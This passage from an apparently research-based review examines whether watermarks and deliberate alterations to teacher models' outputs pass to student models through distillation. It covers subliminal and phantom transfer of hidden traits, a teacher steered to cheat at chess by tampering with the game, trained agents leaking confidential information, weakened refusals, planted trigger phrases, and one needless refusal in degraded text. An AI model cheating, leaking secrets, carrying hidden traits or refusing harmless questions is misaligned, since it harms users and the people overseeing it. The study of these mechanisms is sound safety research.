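| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |

The increase for Llama could be chance, but the other two appeared again when the researchers repeated the training. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the damage to answers that discuss a dangerous subject carefully instead of refusing. In a preliminary test, removing those answers reduced or reversed the damage.

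This experiment used no deliberate watermark, and the same loss could affect students whether they were trained on marked or unmarked answers. But the experiment shows that *m* × *s* is a limit only for perfect copies. Real students might differ by more, especially if a few unsafe examples have a large effect. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small set of explicitly harmful examples can undo a model's safety training.

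### Learning the key's preferences

The keyed preferences carry no meaning, so over many windows they should favour cautious wording about as often as reckless wording.

The possible exception is the first word of a reply, where a short window and a fixed key can favour the same openings in every conversation. If the key favours "Sure", even a dataset of mathematics solutions, which contains no refusals, could teach a student to begin more of its replies that way, including when somebody asks for help with a scam. The copying limit wouldn't apply, because the student would have learned the habit from harmless prompts.

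The effect would be largest for borderline requests. Suppose training doubles the odds that a student opens with a helpful reply rather than a refusal. A student that used to refuse a request 99% of the time would still refuse it 98% of the time, but one that used to refuse half the time would now refuse only a third of the time. A different watermark key could just as easily favour refusals and make the student too cautious. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, since nobody seems to have measured whether students pick up a watermark's preference for certain opening words.

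### Hidden traits in unrelated text

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from text that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*:

1. The researchers give the teacher a hidden instruction such as "You love owls."
2. They ask it to continue short sequences of numbers.
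3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They train a student on the rest, without the instruction. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the animal its teacher prefers. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, students trained on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats. A student with the smallest possible adapters named cats 87% of the time, while one with all its parameters trainable did so 3% of the time.

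Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed only between models with the same base. For example, it didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Owls*.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats has roughly the effect of adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's internal activations. In the teacher's network, this vector makes "cat" more likely and slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same network can predict the teacher's numbers better by learning a similar vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. Other networks represent concepts differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't give them that preference. When Blank and colleagues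 removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

A watermark can pass from a teacher to a student built on a different network, because its pattern is in the text itself. For example, Pan and colleagues' Llama students inherited watermarks from a GLM teacher.

A watermark also changes only the sampler and leaves the teacher's network unchanged, even when it makes the teacher give more unsafe answers. In the subliminal-learning experiments, researchers deliberately changed the teacher's internal state, which affected everything it wrote. A watermarked teacher's mathematics solutions shouldn't carry a hidden tendency to help with fraud, because the network never acquired one. However, the teacher continues from whatever words the sampler picks. If the key favours an eager opening, the rest of the answer may become more eager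 too, and a student could learn that tone.

Blank and colleagues' tests with random vectors are also somewhat reassuring. Students learned to imitate teachers that had random vectors added to their activations, but acquired a recognisable trait only when the vector had a meaning. A watermark's preferences are also random, but they apply to words rather than activations, so the comparison isn't exact.

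### How much lost refusal a student inherits

Subliminal learning can pass on cheating as well as favourite animals. Dubiński and colleagues used a steering vector to make a teacher cheat at chess by tampering with the game, then trained students on number sequences it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers steered with random vectors did so in at most 7.3%.

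For refusals, the most useful measurements come from Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse by changing its activations, had it answer harmless prompts, and trained a student with the same base model on the answers. A control student trained on the ordinary teacher's answers to the same prompts. They then measured how many of 100 harmful requests each model answered unsafely, and calculated how much of the change had passed on:

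τ = (student − control student) / (altered teacher − ordinary teacher)

With the strongest alteration, the Qwen2.5-7B teacher's unsafe answers rose from 4% to 92%. The student reached 60% and the control 6%, so τ was 54/88, or 0.61. For Llama-2-7B, the highest τ was 0.32, excluding one estimate that was unreliable because the teacher had changed too little.

The milder alterations are closer to what a watermark does, but their results are less clear. When the Qwen teacher's rate rose to 23%, the student's reached 12%, six points above the control. With 100 prompts per model, the standard error of that difference is about four points, so it could be due to chance. The Llama teacher reached 45%, while its student stayed at 5%, three points above the control. Even if a student's shift were 0.61 times its teacher's, a 3.9-point shift in the teacher would produce a 2.4-point shift in the student.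 The ratio might be much lower for a watermark, because watermarking doesn't change the network.

Transfer can also depend on how similar the test prompt is to the training prompts. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves. The student named wolves 50% of the time when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but 13% of the time with no system prompt. The original model named them 9% of the time. The researchers traced much of the effect to tokens that appear in both training and testing, such as the system prompt and the chat format.

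Nief and colleagues also concluded that the transfer happens only with adapters, and only with adapters of a suitable size. Feng and colleagues later showed that this result came partly from using the same learning rate for every size. When they tuned the learning rate for each size, the smallest adapters transferred the preference best. With 500,000 examples, even a student without adapters acquired it strongly. A negative result from one small experiment therefore can't rule out transfer in a larger one.

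### Transfer between model families

Hidden traits can sometimes pass between unrelated models when the training text is ordinary language instead of numbers. In 2026, Andrew Draganov and colleagues told a teacher model to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, and had it answer everyday instructions. They removed every answer that mentioned the favoured subject or that a language model judged even slightly favourable to it. Students from other model families still acquired the preference from the remaining answers. The researchers called this phantom transfer.

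Later studies, which Feng and colleagues review, found faint signs of the preference in the remaining answers. People and language models could often identify the preference by reading those answers. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that different teachers express the same bias through different words. Phantom transfer thus resembles a watermark in that the signal is in the text, where any student can learn it. Unlike a watermark's preferences, the signal comes from a trait with a meaning.

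Tang and Yen (2026) found a similar effect with a safety trait in *Imprinting*. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people when it helped achieve a goal, and another to avoid such harm. Both copies answered the same science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers. They then trained students from different base models on these answers and tested them on situations in which an assistant must choose between its task and people's safety. The table shows how often each model avoided harm.

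| Model | Harm-accepting version | Harm-avoiding version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Qwen3-32B | 24.9% | 56.3% | 31.4 points |
| Student, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Student, Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |

The students differed almost as much as their teachers did, although the training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and one of their three students showed little difference.

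The students' willingness to answer openly harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. But the teachers hardly differed on those requests, so the experiment can't show whether a difference in refusals would have passed to the students.

Much of the signal came from a small share of the text. At about 2% of positions, the two teachers would have chosen different next words, such as "how" for the harm-accepting teacher. When Tang and Yen excluded those positions from training, the difference between the students fell by 29% for Qwen and 59% for Granite. Whether a word carried the signal depended on its context. A random key is unlikely to reproduce this pattern, because it would have to favour the right words in the right contexts.

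Further safety training reduced the difference without removing it. After one common method of this training, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 65.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a student of the ordinary teacher. So if a watermark did pass on a change in safety, a developer couldn't assume that later training would fully remove it.

### Removing the harmful steps

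In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) tested whether developers could solve the problem for AI agents by deleting anything unsafe from the training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of an agent using software tools. Some of the agent's actions were harmful, such as shutting down another agent's program. Gemini then made a second version of these records with all the harmful actions removed. It also wrote a separate set that was harmless from the start.

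Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on each set and placed the models in a scenario where they could leak confidential information. A model trained on ToolACE, a public dataset of tool use, served as an additional control.

| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| Harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful actions included | 24.9% |

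Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Dixit suggests that the harmful intent remained in the choice of words or the order of the steps. This is consistent with phantom transfer, since Gemini and Llama are different model families. The remaining steps may also follow a plan that included the harmful ones.

More than half of the increase appeared even when the data was harmless from the start, so much of it had nothing to do with harmful intent. The source of the data also mattered, since the trained model leaked in 11.0% of runs instead of 15.5% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote harmless records for the same tasks. The effect may be narrow, because the leaking test used 1,000 runs of a single prompt and other tests found no scheming in any model.

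These results show that a safety filter can miss a real difference between two datasets. They don't predict that watermarked text will make students leak secrets, because watermarking doesn't involve prompting the teacher to plan harmful actions. All the trained models lost similar amounts on TruthfulQA and three other general safety tests, even though their leak rates differed widely. Pan and colleagues' similar TruthfulQA scores are therefore weak evidence that their students would behave alike in other situations.

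### Safety lost through fine-tuning itself

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even without a watermark or a hidden trait, which is the main difficulty in testing whether safety changes pass to the student. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained 138 versions of eight chat models on harmless data. In 84 of those versions, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

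The type of data made a large difference. Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 models trained on it with adapters, by a median of 22 points. GSM8K weakened them in only one of the eight original models. If a distilled student answers more harmful requests after training, the kind of data alone may be the cause. Safety tests therefore need an unmarked control student as much as capability tests do.

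Cao and colleagues also looked for where the change happens inside the models. They trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests by a model's internal activations, then applied it unchanged after fine-tuning. It still worked almost perfectly on activations at the end of the request. But at the last formatting token before the reply, the activations for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones, and they had moved further in models that answered more harmful requests. The model computes the first word of its reply at that token, so if a watermark does affect a student's refusals, the effect is likely to occur there.

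One control student isn't enough, because results can vary widely between training runs. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset three times, changing only the random seed, and the three results differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Most of the effects that watermarking had on unsafe answers from Verma and colleagues' teacher models would be hard to distinguish from such variation. The nine-point gap between Dixit's filtered data and the data that was harmless from the start could also partly reflect chance in training, since only one model was trained on each.

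If a typical spread of 5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3, a researcher would need around 10 marked and 10 unmarked students for an 80% chance of detecting a 3.9-point difference. If the students inherited only half of the teacher's shift, the researcher would need about 40 of each.

A watermark might also change how much safety the fine-tuning itself removes. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports a comparison in which training on human writing raised the harmfulness scores of two Llama models by 1.93 and 0.90 points, while training on machine-written text raised them by only 0.06 and 0.01 on average. One suggested reason is that human text is less predictable to the model, so training on it changes the model more. If so, a green list, which also makes text less predictable, could slightly increase the loss of safety under any key, but this is only a hypothesis.

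Researchers should also look at more than refusal rates. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini still refused many harmful requests after fine-tuning, but some of the answers it did give were more toxic than before.

### How strong the case for concern is

The concern is strongest when a provider keeps one key for a long time and marks the first word of every reply. If the key happens to favour compliant openings, every student trained on the provider's text could become slightly more compliant. The training data could look harmless, so a filter would find nothing to remove, and a developer who noticed the change would probably blame ordinary fine-tuning. Tang and Yen's results make this concern harder to dismiss, because they show that training on correct answers to science questions can change how a student from another model family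 acts when people's safety is at stake.

On the other hand, Tang and Yen trained their teachers to have opposite attitudes to harm, whereas a watermark's preferences are random and give the teacher no such attitude. Blank and colleagues found that random changes to a teacher's activations didn't produce recognisable traits in its students. The watermark's direct effects are also much smaller than those of fine-tuning. An exact copy of the watermarked Qwen2-7B would give 3.9 points more unsafe answers, while training on Alpaca typically added 22 points.

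There is less reason for concern about students trained on mathematics or other narrow subjects, where there is little safety behaviour to copy and fine-tuning usually leaves refusals intact. Students trained on general conversations could plausibly respond somewhat differently to borderline requests, particularly by refusing more of them needlessly if the teacher shifted as much as Phi-3-Mini did.

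An experiment could test the opening-word explanation by training students on text from several keys, with the first few words of each reply watermarked in one version and not in another. If the explanation is right, students trained on different keys should shift in different directions when the opening words are watermarked, and these differences should mostly disappear when they aren't.

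## Outputs altered on purpose to affect the student

Some researchers alter a teacher model's outputs on purpose to affect the student trained on them, either to make it learn less or to teach it a behavior that will later identify it. Their experiments give an idea of how much a small change in training data can do when it is designed to affect the student. Ordinary watermarking changes word choices without regard to what a student will learn from them.

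### Antidistillation sampling

Reasoning models write out long solutions, which make good training material for competitors. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed choosing the teacher's words so that its solutions stay useful to a reader but are poor training data for a student. The provider doesn't know which student a competitor will train, so it uses its own model, called the proxy, as a stand-in.

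The provider also chooses a loss ℓ that measures how badly the proxy does at a task, such as predicting the solutions in a reasoning benchmark. If the proxy trained on a token *v*, its parameters θ would move a small step in the direction that makes *v* more likely. The effect of that step on ℓ is proportional to

Δ(*v*) = ⟨∇ℓ(θ), ∇ log *p*(*v*; θ)⟩

A positive Δ means that learning the token makes the proxy worse at the task. Computing this directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary. But the inner product is symmetrical, so the provider can move the parameters along ∇ℓ instead and look at how each token's probability changes:

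Δ(*v*) ≈ [log *p*(*v*; θ + ε∇ℓ) − log *p*(*v*; θ)] / ε

The procedure then has three steps:

1. Before generating any text, compute ∇ℓ once and save a second copy of the proxy, moved slightly along it. This copy is a little worse at the task than the original.
2. At each position, run both copies on the text so far to get Δ for every token.
3. Add λΔ(*v*) to the teacher's log-probability for each token, after dividing the log-probability by the temperature, and sample as usual.

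The strength λ determines how far the teacher departs from its normal choices. One published example uses λ = 0.00248. With ε = 0.0001, this multiplies the weight of a token that is 8% more likely under the worse copy by 1.08^24.8, or about 6.7. Watermarking with δ = 2 multiplies a green token's weight by 7.4, so the two methods can change a single choice by similar amounts, though they favour different tokens.

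Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher from DeepSeek, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student, the last two with 3 billion parameters each. When antidistillation sampling left the teacher with 70% accuracy on mathematics problems, a student trained on the teacher's solutions did worse than before training. Raising the sampling temperature had this effect on the student only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports the same trade-off, with the student's accuracy falling by about 40% when the teacher's falls by about 20%.

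Paying customers would get the worse answers too, and the damage is easy to see in the sample solutions that Savani and colleagues print at several strengths. At 82% teacher accuracy, a correct solution about a girl saving for a wallet ends by calling her "Stingy Betty". At 71%, a solution about a painter's sales opens with stray words such as "fiber" and the apology "I'm not designed to help with painting charges or sales calculations", then gives the right answer. At 28%, much of the text is gibberish in English and Chinese. The apology is a needless refusal, so a student trained on such text might learn to refuse harmless questions as well as to reason badly.

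### Why aimed changes do more than random ones

Antidistillation sampling pushes the student in the same direction at every position. At temperature 1 and for small λ, it raises the average Δ of the chosen token by about λ times the variance of Δ, which is never negative. The harm therefore grows in proportion to the number of tokens in the training set.

A watermark's key has no connection with Δ, so the tokens it favours would slightly harm the student's reasoning at some positions and slightly help it at others. A million tokens that each moved the loss by one unit in the same direction would move it by a million units in total, but if their directions were random and independent, the total would typically be about a thousand.

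This comparison assumes that each choice is independent, which isn't true when a window recurs under a fixed key. The green list also flattens the probabilities, and that effect doesn't cancel out. But over a large and varied dataset, random preferences should affect a student's skills far less than aimed ones of the same size.

Savani and colleagues tested whether targeting the student matters by running a control that shuffled the penalties among the tokens and flipped their signs at random. This kept the changes as large as before but removed the information about the student. The researchers call this control a strong baseline, which suggests that untargeted noise of that size does some damage. A watermark strong enough to fill the teacher's text with mistakes could presumably harm the student too.

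### Rewriting the reasoning

Later methods try to harm the student without visibly damaging the text. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) notes that antidistillation sampling can make a teacher switch languages while answering an English question. It replaces the proxy with a small adapter trained in advance, and the provider can adjust the adapter's strength with one setting. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) targets a few influential parts of the reasoning, and *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) edits the reasoning's basic structure.

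*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) steers the teacher into a different style of reasoning when a request looks like an attempt at distillation, by adding precomputed vectors to the teacher's activations. The steering is meant to keep the answers correct. This builds on a 2025 finding by Lippmann and Yang that much of what students gain from reasoning text comes from copying its style. Unlike a watermark, the method alters the teacher's internal state, so a student built on the same base model might also pick up the steering, as in the experiments on hidden traits.

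The largest published effect comes from having a second model rewrite the teacher's solutions. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for the most damaging rewriting instruction. One language model proposed instructions, another rewrote the solutions following them, and the researchers scored each instruction by how much accuracy proxy students lost after training on the rewritten solutions.

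Students trained on the rewritten solutions scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of problems. Their accuracy was up to 61.3% lower than that of students trained on the original solutions, and more capable students lost more accuracy. Paraphrasing the rewritten text before training reduced accuracy further.

Meanwhile, the accuracy of the answers a user would receive rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. This gain came mostly from using a larger model for the rewriting, rather than from the method itself. The rewriting model had 120 billion parameters and the teacher 7 billion, and Ma and colleagues explain that the rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A provider whose teacher is already its best model couldn't expect such a gain and would still have to pay for the rewriting.

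Still, the result shows that correct answers and coherent reasoning don't guarantee good training data. The TextSeal experiments kept only correct, non-repetitive solutions, and this kind of filter might let rewritten solutions through. A harmful change could therefore have passed the filter and lowered the scores of students trained on watermarked text, so their good scores are some evidence against such a change.

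### Whether the damage lasts

Most of these studies test the student immediately after distillation, but a competitor would probably keep training it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen student on text from antidistillation sampling and then applied reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems and training makes its correct answers more likely. The study used three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to normal.

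At the two lower strengths, the student's disadvantage almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. The student also did better than a model that had reinforcement learning without distillation, so the altered text had still taught it something useful. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, where the teacher performed very badly. Javaheri and colleagues think a provider would probably not accept even a 10% loss for the teacher.

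The experiment covered one student with half a billion parameters and one defence, so it doesn't show whether students recover from rewritten reasoning. Ma and colleagues tested only supervised training. But the recovery suggests that if an ordinary watermark lowered a student's mathematics score by a point or two, later training on problems with checkable answers could make up the loss. Reinforcement learning of this kind rewards correct answers, so there is less reason to expect it to repair a change in refusals or manner.

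Competitors may also notice the alterations. In a 2026 advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI report that the Chinese AI companies they accuse of distillation run quality checks to detect such defences.

### Are the degraded students less safe?

These studies measure the degraded students' accuracy, mostly in mathematics, and none seems to report how the students respond to harmful requests. Savani and colleagues mention safety only as a motive, noting that distilled models often fail to inherit a teacher's safe behaviour. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) similarly claims that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but gives no measurements.

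The nearest evidence comes from *DistillGuard* (2026), which tested students after corrupting up to 30% of their training examples. As the share of corrupted examples rose, the MT-Bench conversation score fell steadily from 8.20 to 7.63, while scores in mathematics and programming stayed within about 3% of normal. Mathematics and programming tests, which researchers have used most on students of watermarked teachers, can therefore miss changes in a student's behavior.

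In principle, a provider could use antidistillation sampling to target a student's behaviour directly, though nobody seems to have tried this. Savani and colleagues note that ℓ can measure any capability the provider wants to influence, so it could measure how often the proxy refuses harmful requests.

Secretly altering answers can also harm honest users. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised in June for invisible safeguards in Claude Fable 5 that changed its answers to suspected distillers. Researchers had objected that hidden degradation could distort their evaluations. Anthropic now sends such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the model's system card that describes limits on a different kind of request, help with developing frontier language models,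 so the exact scope of the original safeguards is unclear.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. That figure doesn't measure how well a student learns from the text they still obtain.

### Fingerprints chosen for the student

A provider can use the same mathematics to make a watermark easier to inherit. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, look for tokens that will do most to raise a student's probability of writing green words. If *q*(*v*) is the proxy's probability for token *v*, and *L* is its total probability for all the green tokens at that position, the sampler adds λΔ(*v*) to the teacher's log-probability, where

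Δ(*v*) = *q*(*v*)(1 − *L*) if *v* is green, and −*q*(*v*)*L* if *v* is red

An ordinary green list gives every green token the same boost, even one that makes no sense in the sentence. This formula gives most of the boost to green tokens that were already likely, so it changes the text less.

Xu and colleagues compared the green list at δ = 6 with the fingerprint at λ = 140. The teacher solved 66% of the GSM8K problems with the green list and 67% with the fingerprint. Suppose the proxy and the teacher both give a red token a probability of 99% and a green token 1%. At these settings and temperature 1, the teacher would output the green token 80% of the time with the green list, but only 14% of the time with the fingerprint. If both tokens had a probability of 50%, the teacher would output the green one almost every time with either method.

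They then trained 100 students on each kind of marked text and 100 on unmarked text. In the hardest test, they had only the students' written output, didn't use the exact training text, and used a proxy from a different model family. At a threshold that none of the unmarked students passed, they detected 55% of the fingerprinted students and 24% of the green-list students. Because they tested only 100 unmarked students, the true false-alarm rate at that threshold could still be as high as 3%.

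The fingerprint had no clear advantage when the testers had the exact training text and the student differed from the proxy. When the proxy and the student were the same model, the fingerprint hardly lowered the student's GSM8K score, while the green list lowered it more.

These marks are much stronger than ordinary watermarks. At δ = 6, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of about 400, compared with 7.4 at δ = 2. Ma and colleagues found that the same teacher scored 88.8% without a mark on a corrected version of the GSM8K test, so either mark seems to have lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20 points. Any harm to the student here is therefore weak evidence that a watermark would do harm if it left the teacher's answers intact.

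### Habits as marks

A mark can also be a visible habit. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) instructed a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher to end its answers with a follow-up question about what the user was trying to do. They trained 63 students from three model families, each with about a billion parameters, including 18 controls that learned from answers without the habit. The students then answered 561 new prompts without any special instruction, and a language model judged their answers.

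The table shows how often each model asked such a question. In the middle column, only about a fifth of the training answers came from the teacher with the instruction.

| Model | No marked answers | About 20% marked | All marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama teacher | 0.2% | 17.9% | 90.9% |
| Gemma students | 0.0% | 15.5% | 80.9% |
| OLMo students | 0.7% | 32.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen students | 1.7% | 16.0% | 41.1% |

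In the last column, transfer as a share of the teacher's rate averaged 88.9% for Gemma, 80.9% for OLMo and 45.2% for Qwen, with three students in each average. The change is much larger than that from an inherited token watermark, which raised the share of green words by only about one percentage point in several of the earlier experiments.

The students also learned a less obvious pattern. The teacher included conditional advice, such as "In practice, this works best when…", in about a fifth of its answers. The students did so in 7% to 12% of theirs, at least four times as often as the controls.

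The OLMo students produced questions almost twice as often as the teacher whose answers they were trained on. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small student can't learn which prompts trigger the habit, so it shows the habit on all prompts at the average rate. That would explain the Gemma and Qwen results but not the excess in OLMo, for which they have only a tentative explanation. The excess means that the teacher's rate isn't a firm upper limit on the student's, which matters for any estimate of how many unsafe answers or refusals a student will copy.

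In one study, 20 lab members rated conversations with and without the habits within about 0.2 points of each other on a five-point scale. So a habit can change what a student does without bothering users much.

A habit has drawbacks as evidence of copying, though. Many chatbots ask follow-up questions anyway, so Yang and colleagues used students without chat training. There is also no random key from which to calculate the chance of an innocent match. A developer who notices the habit can delete the questions before training. Yang and colleagues tested rewording the prompts, which reduced the teacher's rate to 60%, but did not test rewriting the answers.

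Ma and colleagues had the rewriting model insert a secret phrase of the form "trigger = target" into only 10% of the teacher's solutions, then checked whether a student given the trigger would supply the target. With 20 queries, they detected the mark in at least 99% of trials for all three students, with false alarms in no more than 2%. An ordinary green list went undetected in both Llama students and was detected in 88% of trials for the Qwen student. Twenty answers contain far too little text to detect most inherited token watermarks, so this comparison favours the trigger. The experiment also shows how readily a student learns an association planted in a small part of its training data.

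### Marks carried by scores

Some developers train a student on a stronger model's scores instead of its text. The student writes several answers to each prompt, the stronger model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that the company providing the scores can still leave a mark on the student.

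The provider first registers a preference between two acceptable alternatives, such as double or single quotation marks in code. The evaluator then returns

*r* = clip(*r*₀ + ρ*R* · *e* · *c* · φ)

Here *r*₀ is the ordinary score on a scale from 0 to *R* = 100, and clipping keeps the result on that scale. The sign φ is +1 or −1 depending on which alternative the answer uses, and *c* is +1 or −1 depending on which one the provider has registered. The value of *e* is 1 if the answer scores at least 60 and clearly uses one of the alternatives, and 0 otherwise. With ρ = 0.05, an answer gains 5 points for using the registered alternative and loses 5 for using the other.

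Answers whose ordinary scores differ by more than 10 points therefore keep their order, which protects quality. But among answers of similar quality, the preference alone can determine which ones score higher. The training method compares 16 answers to the same prompt and divides each score's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 would ordinarily score 90 and half use each kind of quotation mark, the returned scores are 95 and 85. The division turns these into +1 and −1, the same values the two halves would get if they differed by 50 points.

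Li and colleagues trained two students with one preference at a time. In code, the preference was for double over single quotation marks. In mathematics, it was for a closing paragraph with "Therefore" rather than "So". The table compares these students with students trained on ordinary scores. It shows how much the share of correct, classifiable answers using the registered alternative rose, and how much the task score changed. Both figures are in percentage points, averaged over four training runs.

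| Student | Test | Shift in preference | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | HumanEval+ (code) | +17.7 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | MBPP+ (code) | +33.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K (mathematics) | +43.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | SVAMP (mathematics) | +64.9 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | HumanEval+ (code) | +9.8 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | MBPP+ (code) | +10.9 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | GSM8K (mathematics) | +6.0 | +0.7 |
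| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | SVAMP (mathematics) | +11.8 | −0.3 |

The preference shifted by 6.0 to 64.9 points, while task scores changed by about two points at most. The largest gain was on HumanEval+, which has only 164 problems, so it amounts to three or four problems and isn't good evidence that the mark helps.

The marks can also affect how the student solves problems. With GPT-6 Astra as the evaluator, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen student learned four preferences at once, such as whether to use classical or coordinate geometry, and direct counting or inclusion–exclusion. On six benchmarks it hadn't trained on, the student used the registered methods 8.9 to 19.1 points more often, and its task scores rose by less than a point.

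Averaged over two benchmarks, even an adjustment of 1 point out of 100 shifted the same student's preferences by 4.2 points, and the usual adjustment of 5 points shifted them by about 15. Doubling the adjustment to 10 points added less than 2 points to the shift and began to lower task scores.

Further training on ordinary conversations reduced the Llama student's mathematics preference from 43.6 to 39.2 points on GSM8K and hardly affected the larger student's choice of methods. Deliberate removal by rewarding the opposite alternatives worked better, cutting the larger student's shift to 1.8 points.

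To detect the mark, the provider gives the suspect model new problems and compares its score with those of reference models. A correct answer scores +1 if it uses the registered alternative and −1 if it uses the other. Answers that are wrong or can't be classified score 0. Li and colleagues trained 100 unmarked reference models for each of two settings, half of them with different preferences. All eight marked students scored higher than every reference model in their setting. The marked students averaged at least 0.066, while the reference models averaged 0.015 or less. None of 40 unmarked students from other model families crossed the threshold.

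The separation is wide, but it doesn't support a very small *p*-value. Exceeding all 100 references gives *p* = 1/101, and finding no false alarms among 40 controls is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. The key adds little evidence because its four two-way preferences allow only 16 combinations, so a model not trained on the provider's outputs could match it by chance. A provider would also have to train the reference models, which took about 20 million student answers in the Llama setting. It wouldn't normally know the suspect's training data well enough to make them comparable.

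### How ordinary watermarks differ

Choosing "Therefore" over "So" is a choice between equivalent words, like most choices that a text watermark makes. This preference became far stronger in the Llama student than any trace in the earlier experiments with longer windows, yet the student did no worse at mathematics. A strong and consistent preference can evidently leave skills intact if the alternatives are equally good. This supports the view that ordinary watermarks mainly change which of several suitable words a student picks.

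Antidistillation sampling and trace rewriting damage the student because someone chose the changes for their effect on it. The follow-up questions and the preferred problem-solving methods leave the student about as useful but change what it does, because the same preference recurs across many prompts and concerns the content of the answer.

A watermark's preferences usually have neither property, since they vary with the window and ignore meaning. The possible exceptions are a fixed green list and the first word of a reply. In those cases the training data would contain a consistent habit, as it did in Yang and colleagues' experiments, and the student would probably copy it. A change confined to borderline requests would be harder to learn from ordinary data, because such requests might account for only one in a hundred, while the habit in Yang and colleagues' data appeared in about one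 training answer in five.

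## Watermarks in deployed models

The student models in these experiments learned from text that researchers had watermarked for the purpose. Several commercial chatbots now watermark their ordinary output, so a developer can train on watermarked text without knowing it.

### Who marks text now

Google has used SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024. Anthropic adopted a version of the same method in August 2026, and OpenAI announced a different one in October.

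By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with a text watermark, including some released well before August. The watermark covers Claude's apps, its API and the versions offered on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. It applies worldwide because Anthropic doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. Users can't turn it off (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*). Six of the older models may not mark text reliably when the user changes the temperature or either of two related sampling settings.

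*OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, applies to eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the European Union, and that API customers anywhere can opt in. A competitor collecting training data through the API has no reason to opt in. OpenAI's watermark will therefore reach student models mainly through text that people copy out of ChatGPT, whereas Claude's can also reach them through text bought in bulk.

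textGrain combines ideas from the green list and Gumbel-max. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that it preserves the model's probabilities on average but sets an explicit limit on how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use. This reduces repetition and makes the mark harder to detect. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages when set to flag 1% of unmarked ones. Leaving more to chance should also give a student model weaker preferences to learn, but nobody seems to have tested this.

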